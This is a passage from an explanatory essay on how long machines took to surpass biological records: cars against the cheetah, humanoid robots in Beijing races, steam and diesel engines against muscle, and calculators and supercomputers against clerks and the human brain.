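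The starting date also affects whether progress seems to have slowed after cars matched the cheetah. Benz's car managed about 16 kilometres per hour. Going from there to 103.5 in 13 years means that speed doubled about every 4.8 years, and at that pace cars would have reached ten times the cheetah's speed 16 years after parity. Going from Cugnot's 4 kilometres per hour to 103.5 in 130 years means a doubling every 28 years, and at that pace cars would have taken 92 years after parity. They actually took 98, so progress slowed drastically if one starts from Benz and hardly changed if one starts from Cugnot.

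Doubling the cheetah's speed took 11 years. A Stanley steam car fell less than 2 kilometres per hour short in 1906, and Barney Oldfield reached 212 kilometres per hour in a petrol-driven Blitzen Benz at Daytona Beach in March 1910. He drove in only one direction, so the wind could have helped him. Under the later rule, which averages two runs in opposite directions, cars did not double the cheetah's speed until May 1922.

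Ten times the cheetah's speed is 1,035 kilometres per hour, close to the speed of sound. Thrust SSC, a British car with two jet engines driven by the Royal Air Force pilot Andy Green, passed 1,035 on 25 September 1997 in the Nevada desert. On 15 October it averaged 1,228, faster than sound, which is still the land speed record. With the wild cheetahs' speed of 93 instead, the date moves back 32 years to November 1965, when the American driver Craig Breedlove reached 967 in a jet car. Small differences in the cheetah's measured speed change the date more at ten times than at parity because car speeds were rising slowly by then.

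Aircraft took 41 years to go from matching the swift's speed to reaching ten times that speed, and cars took 98 years to do the same with the cheetah. Ten times a cheetah's speed is slightly slower than ten times a swift's, but cars have to drive through the dense air near the ground, while aeroplanes can climb to thinner air. Near the speed of sound, shock waves under a car can also lift it off the ground. And air forces urgently needed faster aeroplanes, while hardly anyone needs a car that does 1,000 kilometres per hour.

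### Running on legs

A wheeled vehicle can reach these speeds only on rails, roads or very flat ground, such as the dry lake bed that Thrust SSC needed. Cheetahs run on natural terrain, and in the study by Wilson and colleagues 24 per cent of runs took place in dense vegetation and another 28 per cent in open shrub or around large trees. Legs arguably evolved to cross uneven ground, a problem that wheeled vehicles avoid. A machine that runs on legs is therefore a closer comparison, although the races so far have been on tracks and roads.

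The starting date again depends on which machine we count as the first. In 1966 engineers at the University of Southern California built the Phony Pony, a four-legged machine that walked under electronic control. In 1973 Waseda University in Japan finished WABOT-1, which is usually considered the first full-size humanoid robot and needed many seconds for each step. The first humanoid that could run, with both feet briefly off the ground, was Sony's small QRIO in 2003.

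Organised races give the most reliable speeds, because someone other than the builder usually keeps the time. In 2022 Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University, set a Guinness record of 24.73 seconds for 100 metres. The other recent results come from races in Beijing.

| Event | Winning or best robot time | Average speed | Human record | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon, April 2025 | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 7.9 km/h | 57 min 20 s | 22.1 km/h |
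| Half-marathon, April 2026 | 50 min 26 s | 25.1 km/h | 57 min 20 s | 22.1 km/h |
| 100 metres, August 2025 | 21.50 s | 16.7 km/h | 9.58 s | 37.6 km/h |
| 100 metres, August 2026 | 8.64 s | 41.7 km/h | 9.58 s | 37.6 km/h |
| 400 metres, August 2026 | 38.15 s | 37.7 km/h | 43.03 s | 33.5 km/h |

Only six of the 21 robots in the 2025 half-marathon finished, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026), and operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). A year later more than 100 teams entered, and the winner was Lightning, a self-steering robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor. Another Honor robot finished faster, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but a person was controlling it remotely and the scoring favoured autonomy, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon,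 posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

The race rules allowed teams to pick up a robot that fell, but a human runner who accepted such help would face disqualification. BGR reported that Lightning needed help after a collision near the finish. It beat the human record by almost seven minutes, so the help probably did not make the difference.

In August 2026, at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, beating Bolt's time. Its time fell to 8.86 seconds three days later and 8.64 the day after that, according to Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). The 2025 figure of 21.50 seconds comes from The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives that year's best time as "over 12 seconds"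 without explaining the difference. The time for 400 metres is from Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

Claims from outside these races need more caution. The Indian Express reported a claim by Chinese state media that Lightning reached 14.5 metres per second (52 kilometres per hour) in a test run, which would be well above Bolt's top speed. In 2012 the American company Boston Dynamics released a video of a four-legged robot running at 45.5 kilometres per hour, slightly above Bolt's top speed. That robot ran on a treadmill, with a cable supplying power and a boom keeping it centred, so it did not have to carry an energy source or stay on course.

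In April 2025 the best half-marathon robot was slower than a typical amateur runner, who takes roughly two hours, and by April 2026 the best robot was faster than every human. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman. This comparison somewhat overstates how quickly the robots improved, because engineers had already spent decades improving motors, batteries and control software, and almost nobody had raced a humanoid over that distance until 2025. Much of the year's gain probably came from new effort. For example, the number of teams at the Games rose from 280 to 666. Engineers can also change a robot's body between races, as Honor did when it lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres before the sprints.

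Stopping is still a problem for robot sprinters. Several of them, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, and staff with fire extinguishers ran to those throwing sparks. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) that the harder questions are whether robots can stop safely, notice obstacles and recover from mistakes. Wild cheetahs, by comparison, can slow by up to 4 metres per second in a single stride.

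The cheetah is also still well ahead on speed. Comparing the robot's average of 41.7 kilometres per hour with Sharp's 103.5 for the cheetah exaggerates the gap, because the robot started from rest and the cheetah had a running start. Over 100 metres from a standstill, a 17-month-old cheetah in Cape Town took 6.19 seconds in 1999, according to Guinness World Records, and one at Cincinnati Zoo took 5.95 in 2012. The best robot takes about 45 per cent longer than the Cincinnati cheetah. A robot that ran twice as fast as Bolt, the mark for clear superiority over humans, would finish in 4.79 seconds and beat both cheetahs.

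## How long did engines take to outdo muscle?

Steam engines could do more work than a horse from the start, but engines took much longer to turn fuel into work as efficiently as muscle turns food into work. No engine clearly did so until 1897, 185 years after the first practical piston engine. Engines matched muscle's power for its weight at about the same time, by 1903 at the latest. Total power came early because builders could get more of it by making an engine bigger. Making an engine bigger improves its efficiency much less, and it adds weight along with power.

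### Total power

In about 1702 the English inventor Thomas Savery set up a steam pump in London to attract customers. It had no piston. Steam filled a copper vessel, cold water on the outside condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed water up a pipe into the vacuum. More steam then forced the water out at the top. In *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, Carr (2011) calculated from the vessel's capacity and its four cycles a minute that the pump delivered 0.85 horsepower.

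Ten years later Thomas Newcomen built the first practical piston engine. Steam filled a cylinder beneath the piston, cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The piston hung from one end of a rocking beam, so its fall raised the pump rods at the other end. According to a description from the time, the engine made 12 strokes a minute, each lifting 10 gallons of water 51 yards. Carr puts that at 4.6 horsepower using the US gallon, but the later British gallon, which holds 10 pounds of water, gives 5.6 horsepower.

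One horsepower is the power needed to lift 550 pounds one foot every second, or about 746 watts. James Watt, the Scottish engineer who improved on Newcomen's design, used the unit to tell buyers how many horses an engine would replace. He observed that a mill horse walked round a circle 12 feet in radius 144 times an hour, and judged that it pulled with a force of 180 pounds. That makes about 32,600 foot-pounds a minute. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, settled on 33,000 in 1783. Other engineers' estimates ranged from about 22,900 to 44,000.

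Watt's figure is close to what a healthy draught horse averages over a full day, according to BBC Science Focus' *How much horsepower does a horse have?* Watkins gives 0.86 horsepower for a draught horse, 0.58 for an ox, 0.43 for a mule and 0.09 for a man. A horse can produce far more power for a few seconds. The highest measurement was 14.9 horsepower, at the 1925 Iowa State Fair, and in 1993 two biologists, R. D. Stevenson and R. J. Wassersug, estimated a theoretical peak of about 24.

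Newcomen's first engine therefore did the work of about five horses, and Savery's pump had nearly matched one. A mine would have needed many more than five horses to match Newcomen's engine, because horses need rest. Savery reckoned that an engine doing the work of two horses at a time replaced ten or twelve. However, engine ratings can overstate useful power. Some American farmers counted one horse as worth about three engine horsepower, according to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, partly because power is lost between the piston and the tool. Newcomen's figure doesn't need that adjustment, since it counts only the water the pump lifted.

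The biological record is much higher if it includes animals that nobody can harness. *Scaling of oscillatory kinematics and Froude efficiency in baleen whales* (Gough, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used suction-cup motion sensors and drone photographs to estimate how much power whales' tails put into pushing them forward. The blue whales, which averaged 22 metres long, produced 0.42 watts per kilogram of body weight in ordinary swimming and 1.85 when speeding up to engulf prey. A blue whale of that length weighs roughly 70 tonnes, so it cruises on about 40 horsepower and can briefly produce about 175.

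Engines reached the whale's cruising power in about 1774, when the English engineer John Smeaton built an improved Newcomen engine at Long Benton colliery. By Carr's calculation, its piston delivered 42 horsepower. The date could easily be wrong by a decade or more, because the whale's figure depends on assumed values for the angle and sweep of its tail and a rough body weight, and the engine's figure ignores losses in the pump. Later engines were clearly more powerful than a cruising whale. The Royal Navy's paddle steamer *Dee*, launched in 1832, had engines of 272 horsepower, and *Harpy*, launched in 1845, had 520. The largest ship engines now deliver about 109,000 horsepower, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Diesel Engine at 120*.

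### Efficiency

Efficiency is the share of the energy in fuel or food that becomes work. Muscle is usually 20 to 25 per cent efficient, but the figure depends on the muscle and on how the energy is counted. As *Locomotion as a Powerful Model to Study Integrative Physiology* explains, gross efficiency divides the work by all the energy the body uses, while net efficiency first subtracts what the body would have used at rest. *Metabolic Cost of Activation and Mechanical Efficiency of Mouse Soleus Muscle* reported a net efficiency of only 12 to 16 per cent for a mouse calf muscle. Much higher figures are suspect. When a computer model of human walking gave muscles a maximum efficiency of about 60 per cent, *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations* treated the result as unrealistic and a fault in the model.

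Eighteenth-century engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot by burning a bushel of coal. With Carr's values for the weight of a bushel (84 pounds) and the heat in British coal, a duty of 7 million equals an efficiency of 1 per cent.

| Engine | Date | Duty (millions) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, average of 15 | about 1770 | 5.6 | 0.8% |
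| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton | 1774 | 9.45 | 1.4% |
| Watt's engine at Wheal Butson, Cornwall | 1792 | 33 | 4.7% |
| Cornish engine at Fowey Consols, one-day trial | 1835 | 125 | 12–16% |
| Diesel's engine | February 1897 | – | 26% |
| Best diesel engines today | – | – | just over 50% |

Newcomen's engine cooled its cylinder with cold water on each stroke, then wasted much of its steam reheating it. In 1765 Watt designed a separate vessel for condensing the steam, so the cylinder could stay hot. This saved coal but did not make engines much stronger. According to the University of Houston's *Steam Engines in England*, Watt's improvements made engines four times as efficient, but his first engines gave only about 6 horsepower. The Wheal Butson engine was better than most. *The Cornish Pumping Engine* gives an average duty of 19.6 million for 17 of Watt's engines in Cornwall in 1793, an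 efficiency of about 2.8 per cent.

Further gains after Watt were less dramatic, according to Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023). In Cornwall, engineers raised the steam pressure and let the steam expand further in the cylinder. Mine owners also published regular reports of each engine's duty, covering 21 engines at first and 61 by 1836, so that everyone could see whose engines did best. The Fowey Consols result is an extreme case, since engines do better in a one-day trial than in normal use, and ordinary Cornish engines did less than half as well. That engine was somewhere between 12 and 16 per cent efficient, depending on how much heat its coal contained, which is level with the mouse's calf muscle but well short of 20 per cent.

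The French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 why steam engines did so badly. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns some of it into work and has to give up the rest at a lower temperature. The most it can turn into work is:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the surroundings ÷ temperature of the hot gas)

Both temperatures are in kelvin, which is degrees Celsius plus 273. Newcomen's steam was at about 100 °C. With surroundings at 15 °C, a perfect engine using that steam would have been 23 per cent efficient, which is not clearly better than muscle. Steam at ten times atmospheric pressure is at about 180 °C, which raises the limit to 36 per cent, but the boilers and seals of the time could rarely hold such pressure. Savery reportedly tried to use steam at that pressure, in a copper boiler with no safety valve.

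Carnot's limit does not apply to muscle because muscle is not a heat engine. Its proteins turn chemical energy directly into movement, without needing a temperature difference. If a muscle at 37 °C were a heat engine in a room at 20 °C, it could turn at most about 5.5 per cent of its energy into work. To reach 25 per cent, it would have to be at 118 °C.

The German engineer Rudolf Diesel outdid muscle by using much hotter gas. A diesel engine squeezes air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel, which burns inside the cylinder, so no boiler has to withstand the heat. Diesel's first prototype failed its test in August 1893, according to DieselNet's *Early History of the Diesel Engine*. On 17 February 1897 Moritz Schröter, a professor in Munich, tested an improved engine. The hot gas turned 35 per cent of the fuel's energy into work on the piston, and 75 per cent of that work reached the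 shaft, for an overall efficiency of 26 per cent. Later that year Diesel's engine reached 30 per cent, twice the figure for petrol engines. Steam engines of the time were around 10 per cent efficient, according to Diesel World, though the best large ones did better. Steam turbines, which Charles Parsons introduced in 1884, reached about 25 per cent only in the 1910s.

The date when engines matched muscle depends more on the choice of muscle than on the choice of engine. In 1897, after 185 years, engines matched muscle that is 20 to 25 per cent efficient. They might have matched the mouse's calf muscle in 1835, after 123 years.

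Low demand for efficiency also lengthened the interval. Carr notes that coal mines kept using Newcomen engines long after Watt's were available, because the mines could fuel them with waste coal that was hard to sell. One Newcomen engine near Bristol, built in the mid-eighteenth century, ran until 1900. Cornwall's tin and copper mines had to bring in coal from elsewhere, so their owners were willing to pay Boulton and Watt a third of the money they saved on it. Diesel's engine also spread slowly after it succeeded. The first ocean-going ship to use one, the Danish freighter *Selandia*, sailed in 1911.

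From Newcomen's 0.8 per cent to Diesel's 26, efficiency doubled about every 37 years. The next doubling took about 90 years, with large ship engines reaching 50 per cent around the 1980s. Progress slowed after engines matched muscle, but for unrelated reasons. Each gain takes an engine closer to Carnot's limit, and its metal parts can withstand only so much heat. The best power stations, which use the exhaust of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, now reach 61 per cent. Since no engine can turn more than 100 per cent of its fuel's energy into work, none will be ten times as efficient as muscle.

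### Power per kilogram

Muscle can sustain at most 100 to 200 watts per kilogram, according to the studies that Stevenson and Wassersug drew on. Its power output depends heavily on how long it has to work. A horse that delivers one horsepower all day gets only about 4 watts from each kilogram of its muscle. A quail's flight muscles reach roughly 400 watts per kilogram, but only for the fraction of a second the bird needs to leave the ground.

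Early engines produced far less power for their weight than this. Smeaton's Long Benton engine, a coal-mine pump from 1774, had moving parts weighing eight and a half tons, so it produced about 3.6 watts per kilogram, even without counting the boiler. Diesel's engine of 1897 was the most efficient in the world, but it weighed 4.5 tonnes and produced 13.4 kilowatts, or 3 watts per kilogram.

Petrol engines improved much faster, because cars and then aeroplanes had to carry their engines. Gottlieb Daimler's engines of the mid-1880s gave roughly 10 watts per kilogram. The engine in the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer weighed roughly 80 kilograms and gave about 9 kilowatts once it had warmed up, or about 110 watts per kilogram, just inside muscle's sustained range. Samuel Langley's rival machine failed to fly that year, but its engine was far better. His assistant Charles Manly got about 39 kilowatts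 from some 94 kilograms, or over 400 watts per kilogram, and sustained that in ten-hour tests. That is twice the most that muscle can sustain and about what quail muscle produces in a momentary burst.

Engines had therefore matched muscle by 1903, 191 years after Newcomen's engine but less than 20 years after the first light petrol engines. They may have done so slightly earlier, because experimenters with flying machines built very light steam engines in the 1890s. The figures for these steam engines are hard to compare with those for petrol engines because they often leave out the boiler.

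Engines took another 28 years to reach 2,000 watts per kilogram, ten times the top of muscle's range. In 1931 the Rolls-Royce R, a racing engine for seaplanes, produced about 2,400 watts per kilogram, but it was built to last only about an hour at that power. Helicopter turbines now sustain around 6,000 watts per kilogram. Electric car motors also reach several thousand, but usually only in short bursts, because they overheat. These figures leave out fuel and batteries, much as the figures for muscle leave out the heart, lungs and stored fat. Whole animals produce far less power per kilogram. Gough and colleagues cite a peak of 23.7 watts per kilogram of body weight for a bottlenose dolphin.

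### Water wheels and windmills

All these intervals start with steam, but machines had been replacing muscle for much longer. In the first century BC, Greek and Roman writers described water wheels that ground grain, and Persia had windmills by about the tenth century AD. A Roman wheel probably delivered a few horsepower, so machines may have been more powerful than a horse some 1,700 years before Newcomen. Nobody measured the power of the first wheels, so it is impossible to know how long water wheels took to surpass a horse.

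If falling water counts as fuel, water wheels passed muscle on efficiency long before Diesel. Smeaton tested models in the 1750s and found that a wheel with water pouring in at the top turned almost two-thirds of the water's energy into work. The result of the contest between the albatross and the solar-powered Zephyr also depended on whether free energy counts. The interval of 185 years applies only to machines that burn fuel, as muscle in effect does.

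Windmills depend on the weather, and a water wheel has to stand beside a river, which may be far from the mine. Steam engines could work wherever someone could bring coal. For decades, though, they were poor at turning machinery, so some mill owners used a steam engine to pump water up to a reservoir and then let it run down over a water wheel. Early water wheels produced far less power per kilogram than muscle, and counting from them lengthens the time to parity from 191 years to nearly 2,000.

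In the table, time to parity runs from Newcomen's engine of 1712. Counting from Savery's pump adds ten years to each interval.

| Metric and rival | Biological record | Parity | Twice the record | Ten times the record | Time to parity | What lengthened the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained power, draught horse | about 1 hp | 1712 (Newcomen) | 1712 | by 1774 | none | Nothing: the first engine was already ahead |
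| Sustained power, blue whale | about 40 hp | about 1774 (Long Benton) | by 1832 | by 1845 | about 62 years | Large cylinders were hard to make accurately |
| Efficiency, muscle | 20–25% | 1897 (Diesel) | about the 1980s | impossible | 185 years | Steam was too cool, boilers were weak, and coal was cheap at the pit |
| Sustained power per kilogram, muscle | 100–200 W/kg | by 1903 (Manly) | by 1903 | 1931 (Rolls-Royce R) | at most 191 years | Pumping engines stood still, so few buyers would pay for a lighter one |

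## How long did calculating machines take to outdo human calculators and brains?

Calculating machines were faster than clerks with pencil and paper by about 1890, some 250 years after Blaise Pascal built one of the first. In the 1940s, their lead grew from about 20 times to tens of thousands of times in under two years. Machines are harder to compare with the whole brain, because nobody knows how much computing the brain does. By the estimate used here, the fastest supercomputer passed it sometime between 2002 and 2018. The brain probably still uses less energy per operation than machines do.

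In the table, time to parity for arithmetic starts with Pascal's machine of 1642. For the brain, it starts in 1945, when engineers finished assembling ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer.

| Metric and rival | Biological record | Parity | Twice the record | Ten times the record | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, clerk with pencil and paper | two five-digit numbers added in 7 seconds | by about 1890 | by about 1890 | between 1900 and 1939 | at most about 250 years |
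| Operations per second, brain (low estimate) | 10¹³ | June 2002 (Earth Simulator) | June 2002 | June 2005 (BlueGene/L) | 57 years |
| Operations per second, brain (middle estimate) | 10¹⁵ | June 2008 (Roadrunner) | November 2010 (Tianhe-1A) | November 2011 (K computer) | 63 years |
| Operations per second, brain (high estimate) | 10¹⁷ | June 2018 (Summit) | June 2020 (Fugaku) | June 2022 (Frontier) | 73 years |

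### Clerks against machines

Pascal, a French mathematician, made his adding machine from interlocking wheels. Wilhelm Schickard, a German professor, had described a calculating machine in 1623, but no example of it survives. Counting boards are far older, and a Greek vase of about 450 BC shows a treasurer using one. But the user of a counting board or an abacus does the carrying, so these devices are closer to tools than to machines.

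For two centuries hardly anyone calculated by machine. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus counts 53 calculating machines built before 1800 and about 690 by 1880. The best known was the arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in France in 1820. It could add, subtract, multiply and divide, but it was as big as an upright piano and the operator had to set each number with levers. Nordhaus tried a version of it and gave up after an hour without completing an addition.

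In 1857 the *Gentleman's Magazine* in London claimed that a practised operator could multiply two eight-digit numbers in 18 seconds on an arithmometer. Johann Dase, a German who was among the fastest mental calculators of the time, reportedly took 54 seconds. If both figures are right, machines were ahead of the best human calculators at multiplication by 1857. But the magazine was repeating a sales point, and nobody seems to have raced Dase against an arithmometer.

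The evidence for addition is later and a little better. Two Americans, Dorr Felt and William Burroughs, invented adding machines with keys, which are much quicker than levers, in 1884 and 1885. In a test that Burroughs's company published in 1909, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a long column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with the machine. The test favored the machine, which the company was selling, because the clerk had to write out every figure that the machine printed. Still, Nordhaus's own estimate for late nineteenth-century machines is similar, at about 6.5 times the speed of hand calculation.

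Machines took much longer to outdo the best abacus users. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion from the Japanese postal ministry competed against the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan. The champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers of three to six digits, and the American took 120. The champion won four of the five contests. He was entering about three digits a second, so the contest largely measured how fast the two men could enter numbers, which limits the speed of any calculator keyed by hand.

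Machines overcame this limit by reading numbers directly. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which the US government used for its 1890 census, read punched cards but could only count them. In a test in 1889 it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, about one every two seconds.

### Nordhaus's scale

To compare a clerk with a modern computer, Nordhaus sets the speed of hand calculation at 1. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 has one unit of computing power. For the earliest machines he relies on addition time. For later ones he draws on several measures, including a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

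computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The numerator represents the amount of information in each operation, and word length is the number of binary digits in a number. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For hand calculation, the numerator is about 15 and the denominator about 16 seconds, so the result is close to 1.

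No single test works for both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus linked tests from different periods into one series. Small errors at each link could have added up. To check, his colleague Ray Fair had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, the Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked series. The figures from before 1945 are less certain, with sources differing by up to a factor of three.

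| Period | Typical machine, as a multiple of hand calculation |
|---|---|
| Late nineteenth century | 6.5 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 |
| 1940s | 1,670 |
| 1950s | 118,000 |
| 1960s | 2.9 million |
| 1970s | 75 million |
| 1980s | 150 million |
| 1990s | 40 billion |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion |

From the middle of the nineteenth century to the period between 1900 and 1939, computing speed doubled about every 17 years. From the 1940s to 2006, it doubled about every two years. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break at 1944, though it can't distinguish that year from nearby ones. This speed-up came half a century or more after machines overtook clerks, and electronics and the Second World War explain it better than the overtaking of clerks does.

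### ENIAC

The US Army needed firing tables, which gunners used to find the right angle for a given distance, and each table required many calculations of a shell's path. In June 1943 the Army gave the University of Pennsylvania a first contract of $61,700 to develop an electronic machine for these calculations. The cost eventually reached $486,804.

ENIAC took 200 microseconds to do one addition, according to Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961), so it could do 5,000 a second. That is 35,000 times as fast as a person adding on paper. The Harvard Mark I, a machine with moving parts that IBM completed in 1944, did three additions a second, according to DatacenterDynamics' *ENIAC at 75*. The speed of the fastest general-purpose machine therefore rose about 1,700-fold from the Mark I to ENIAC.

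The gain on a real task was smaller. According to Weik, a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of a shell that flew for 60 seconds. ENIAC needed 30 seconds, making it 2,400 times as fast. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives the human time as 12 hours, for a ratio of 1,440. Both ratios are consistent with the 35,000 for addition, because desk calculators were already roughly 18 times as fast as pencil and paper.

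The differential analyser, which the army had been using since the mid-1930s, had already taken much of the work from people. It solved the equations with rotating parts instead of digits and took 15 minutes per path, which made it 80 times as fast as a person. ENIAC was only 30 times as fast as the analyser. But the analyser often broke down near the end of a long run and lost the whole calculation.

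ENIAC was also slow to switch tasks. Its operators programmed it by setting switches and plugging in cables, and setting up and checking a new problem took weeks. A person with a desk calculator would have finished a single calculation sooner.

### How much does the brain compute?

Adding numbers on paper uses very little of the brain's capacity. A person who takes 7 seconds per sum performs about 0.14 operations a second, but the same brain recognises faces and follows conversations, which take computers billions of operations or more. To compare the whole brain with a computer, we need to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do everything the brain does.

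The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation, with a string of digits and an exponent. Speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts on the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His main method counts the signals that pass between brain cells:

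1. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Each connects to others at 1,000 to 10,000 junctions called synapses, so there are 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in all.
2. An average neuron sends an electrical pulse somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the two gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses arriving at synapses each second.
3. A computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each arrival. One is enough if the pulse simply adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's activity, and 100 leaves room for more complicated behaviour.

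The product is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The range covers a factor of 10,000 because the uncertainties multiply: tenfold for the synapses, tenfold for the pulses and a hundredfold for the FLOP needed for each arrival.

Better counting would narrow the range a little, but researchers also disagree about which details of the brain matter. Some start with a simple model of the neuron and add detail only when evidence shows it is needed, while others assume all the chemistry matters until someone shows that it doesn't. Earlier estimates in Carlsmith's survey range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, and the highest is for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules.

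Carlsmith checked his range with other methods. One starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. In 1988 Moravec estimated that matching the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, takes a billion calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Another method uses the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information. On its 20 watts, the brain could perform at most about 10²² such erasures a second.

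Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at below 10 per cent. These are estimates of what would be enough, and a more efficient design might need less, so computers may have been fast enough earlier than the dates in the table.

### When supercomputers passed the brain

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year since 1993, using the Linpack test, in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations. In June 1993 the fastest machine reached 5.97 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, about 1/170 of the low estimate for the brain. Japan's Earth Simulator passed the low estimate in 2002 with 3.6 × 10¹³. In the United States, Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ in 2008 and Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018.

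Estimates of the brain's computing speed differ 10,000-fold, but this moves the date when supercomputers matched it by only 16 years, because they were improving so quickly. Nordhaus calculates that their top speed grew by 87 per cent a year between 1993 and 2006. This growth also meant that the best machine needed only three or four years to go from matching the brain to being ten times as fast, whichever estimate is right.

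The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, China, runs at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on the Linpack test, according to TOP500 (2026). That is about 22 times the high estimate and 2,200 times the middle one. LineShine kept first place in November 2026, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported a speed of only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ on HPCG, a test that depends much more on how fast a machine can fetch data from memory. That is a hundredth of its Linpack speed. By HPCG, computers first passed 10¹⁵ in 2018, ten years later than by Linpack, and none has reached 10¹⁷. The brain stores its memories in the same synapses that do the processing, so its work may be more like HPCG than Linpack, but nobody has shown this.

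The top Linpack speed has only doubled since June 2022, when the American machine Frontier led the list. The main reason is the growth of AI data centres rather than slower technology. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that AI companies are buying so many chips and so much memory that new supercomputers are scarce, and that these companies' own data centres mostly don't appear on the list. The two largest of these data centres together hold the equivalent of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with the 16-bit numbers that AI programs use, whereas Linpack uses 64-bit numbers. On paper, the two sites can do about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in total, which is above even the figure that Carlsmith thought a computer was unlikely to need.

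### Energy per operation

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing Carlsmith's estimates by 20 gives the number of operations a computer would have to perform per joule to be as efficient as the brain: 0.5 trillion for the low estimate, 50 trillion for the middle and 5,000 trillion for the high.

The supercomputer figures in the next table come from the speeds and power use in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. The Nvidia chip figures come from Nvidia's own numbers for maximum speed with 16-bit numbers and power rating.

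| Machine | Trillion operations per joule | Brain at 10¹³ | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (2026, 64-bit) | 0.052 | brain 10 times ahead | brain 960 times ahead | brain 96,000 times ahead |
| JUPITER Booster, Germany (2025, 64-bit) | 0.063 | brain 8 times ahead | brain 790 times ahead | brain 79,000 times ahead |
| Nvidia V100 (2017, 16-bit) | 0.42 | brain 1.2 times ahead | brain 120 times ahead | brain 12,000 times ahead |
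| Nvidia A100 (2020, 16-bit) | 0.78 | chip 1.6 times ahead | brain 64 times ahead | brain 6,400 times ahead |
| Nvidia B200 (2024, 16-bit) | 2.5 | chip 5 times ahead | brain 20 times ahead | brain 2,000 times ahead |

The B200 is more efficient than the brain only if the brain's work takes less than 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Chips became more efficient than the brain in 2020 under the low estimate, but are still behind under the middle one. Efficiency rose sixfold in the seven years from the V100 to the B200. At that pace, chips would match the brain under the middle estimate around 2036, if physical limits don't slow them first.

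The B200 does about four times as many operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, which would cut the brain's lead under the middle estimate to a factor of about five. But nobody knows how much precision a copy of the brain would need. The chips' figures are also maximums that real programs rarely reach, and they leave out the rest of the computer and its cooling, much as the brain's 20 watts leave out the heart and lungs.

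Machines surpassed the human brain in energy efficiency at arithmetic long ago. A person who takes 7 seconds to do an addition uses about 140 joules in the brain alone. ENIAC drew almost 200 kilowatts, but it added so quickly that each addition used about 40 joules.

### Why fast hardware was not enough

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both forecast human-level AI partly from the date when computers would match the brain's speed, though they recognised that a computer also needs the right software. When Roadrunner reached the middle estimate of the brain's speed in 2008, nobody could have programmed it to hold a conversation or do an office job.

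Software can lag far behind hardware, as the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any modern laptop has more than enough computing power for a network of that size. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, because researchers didn't know enough about how its neurons work.

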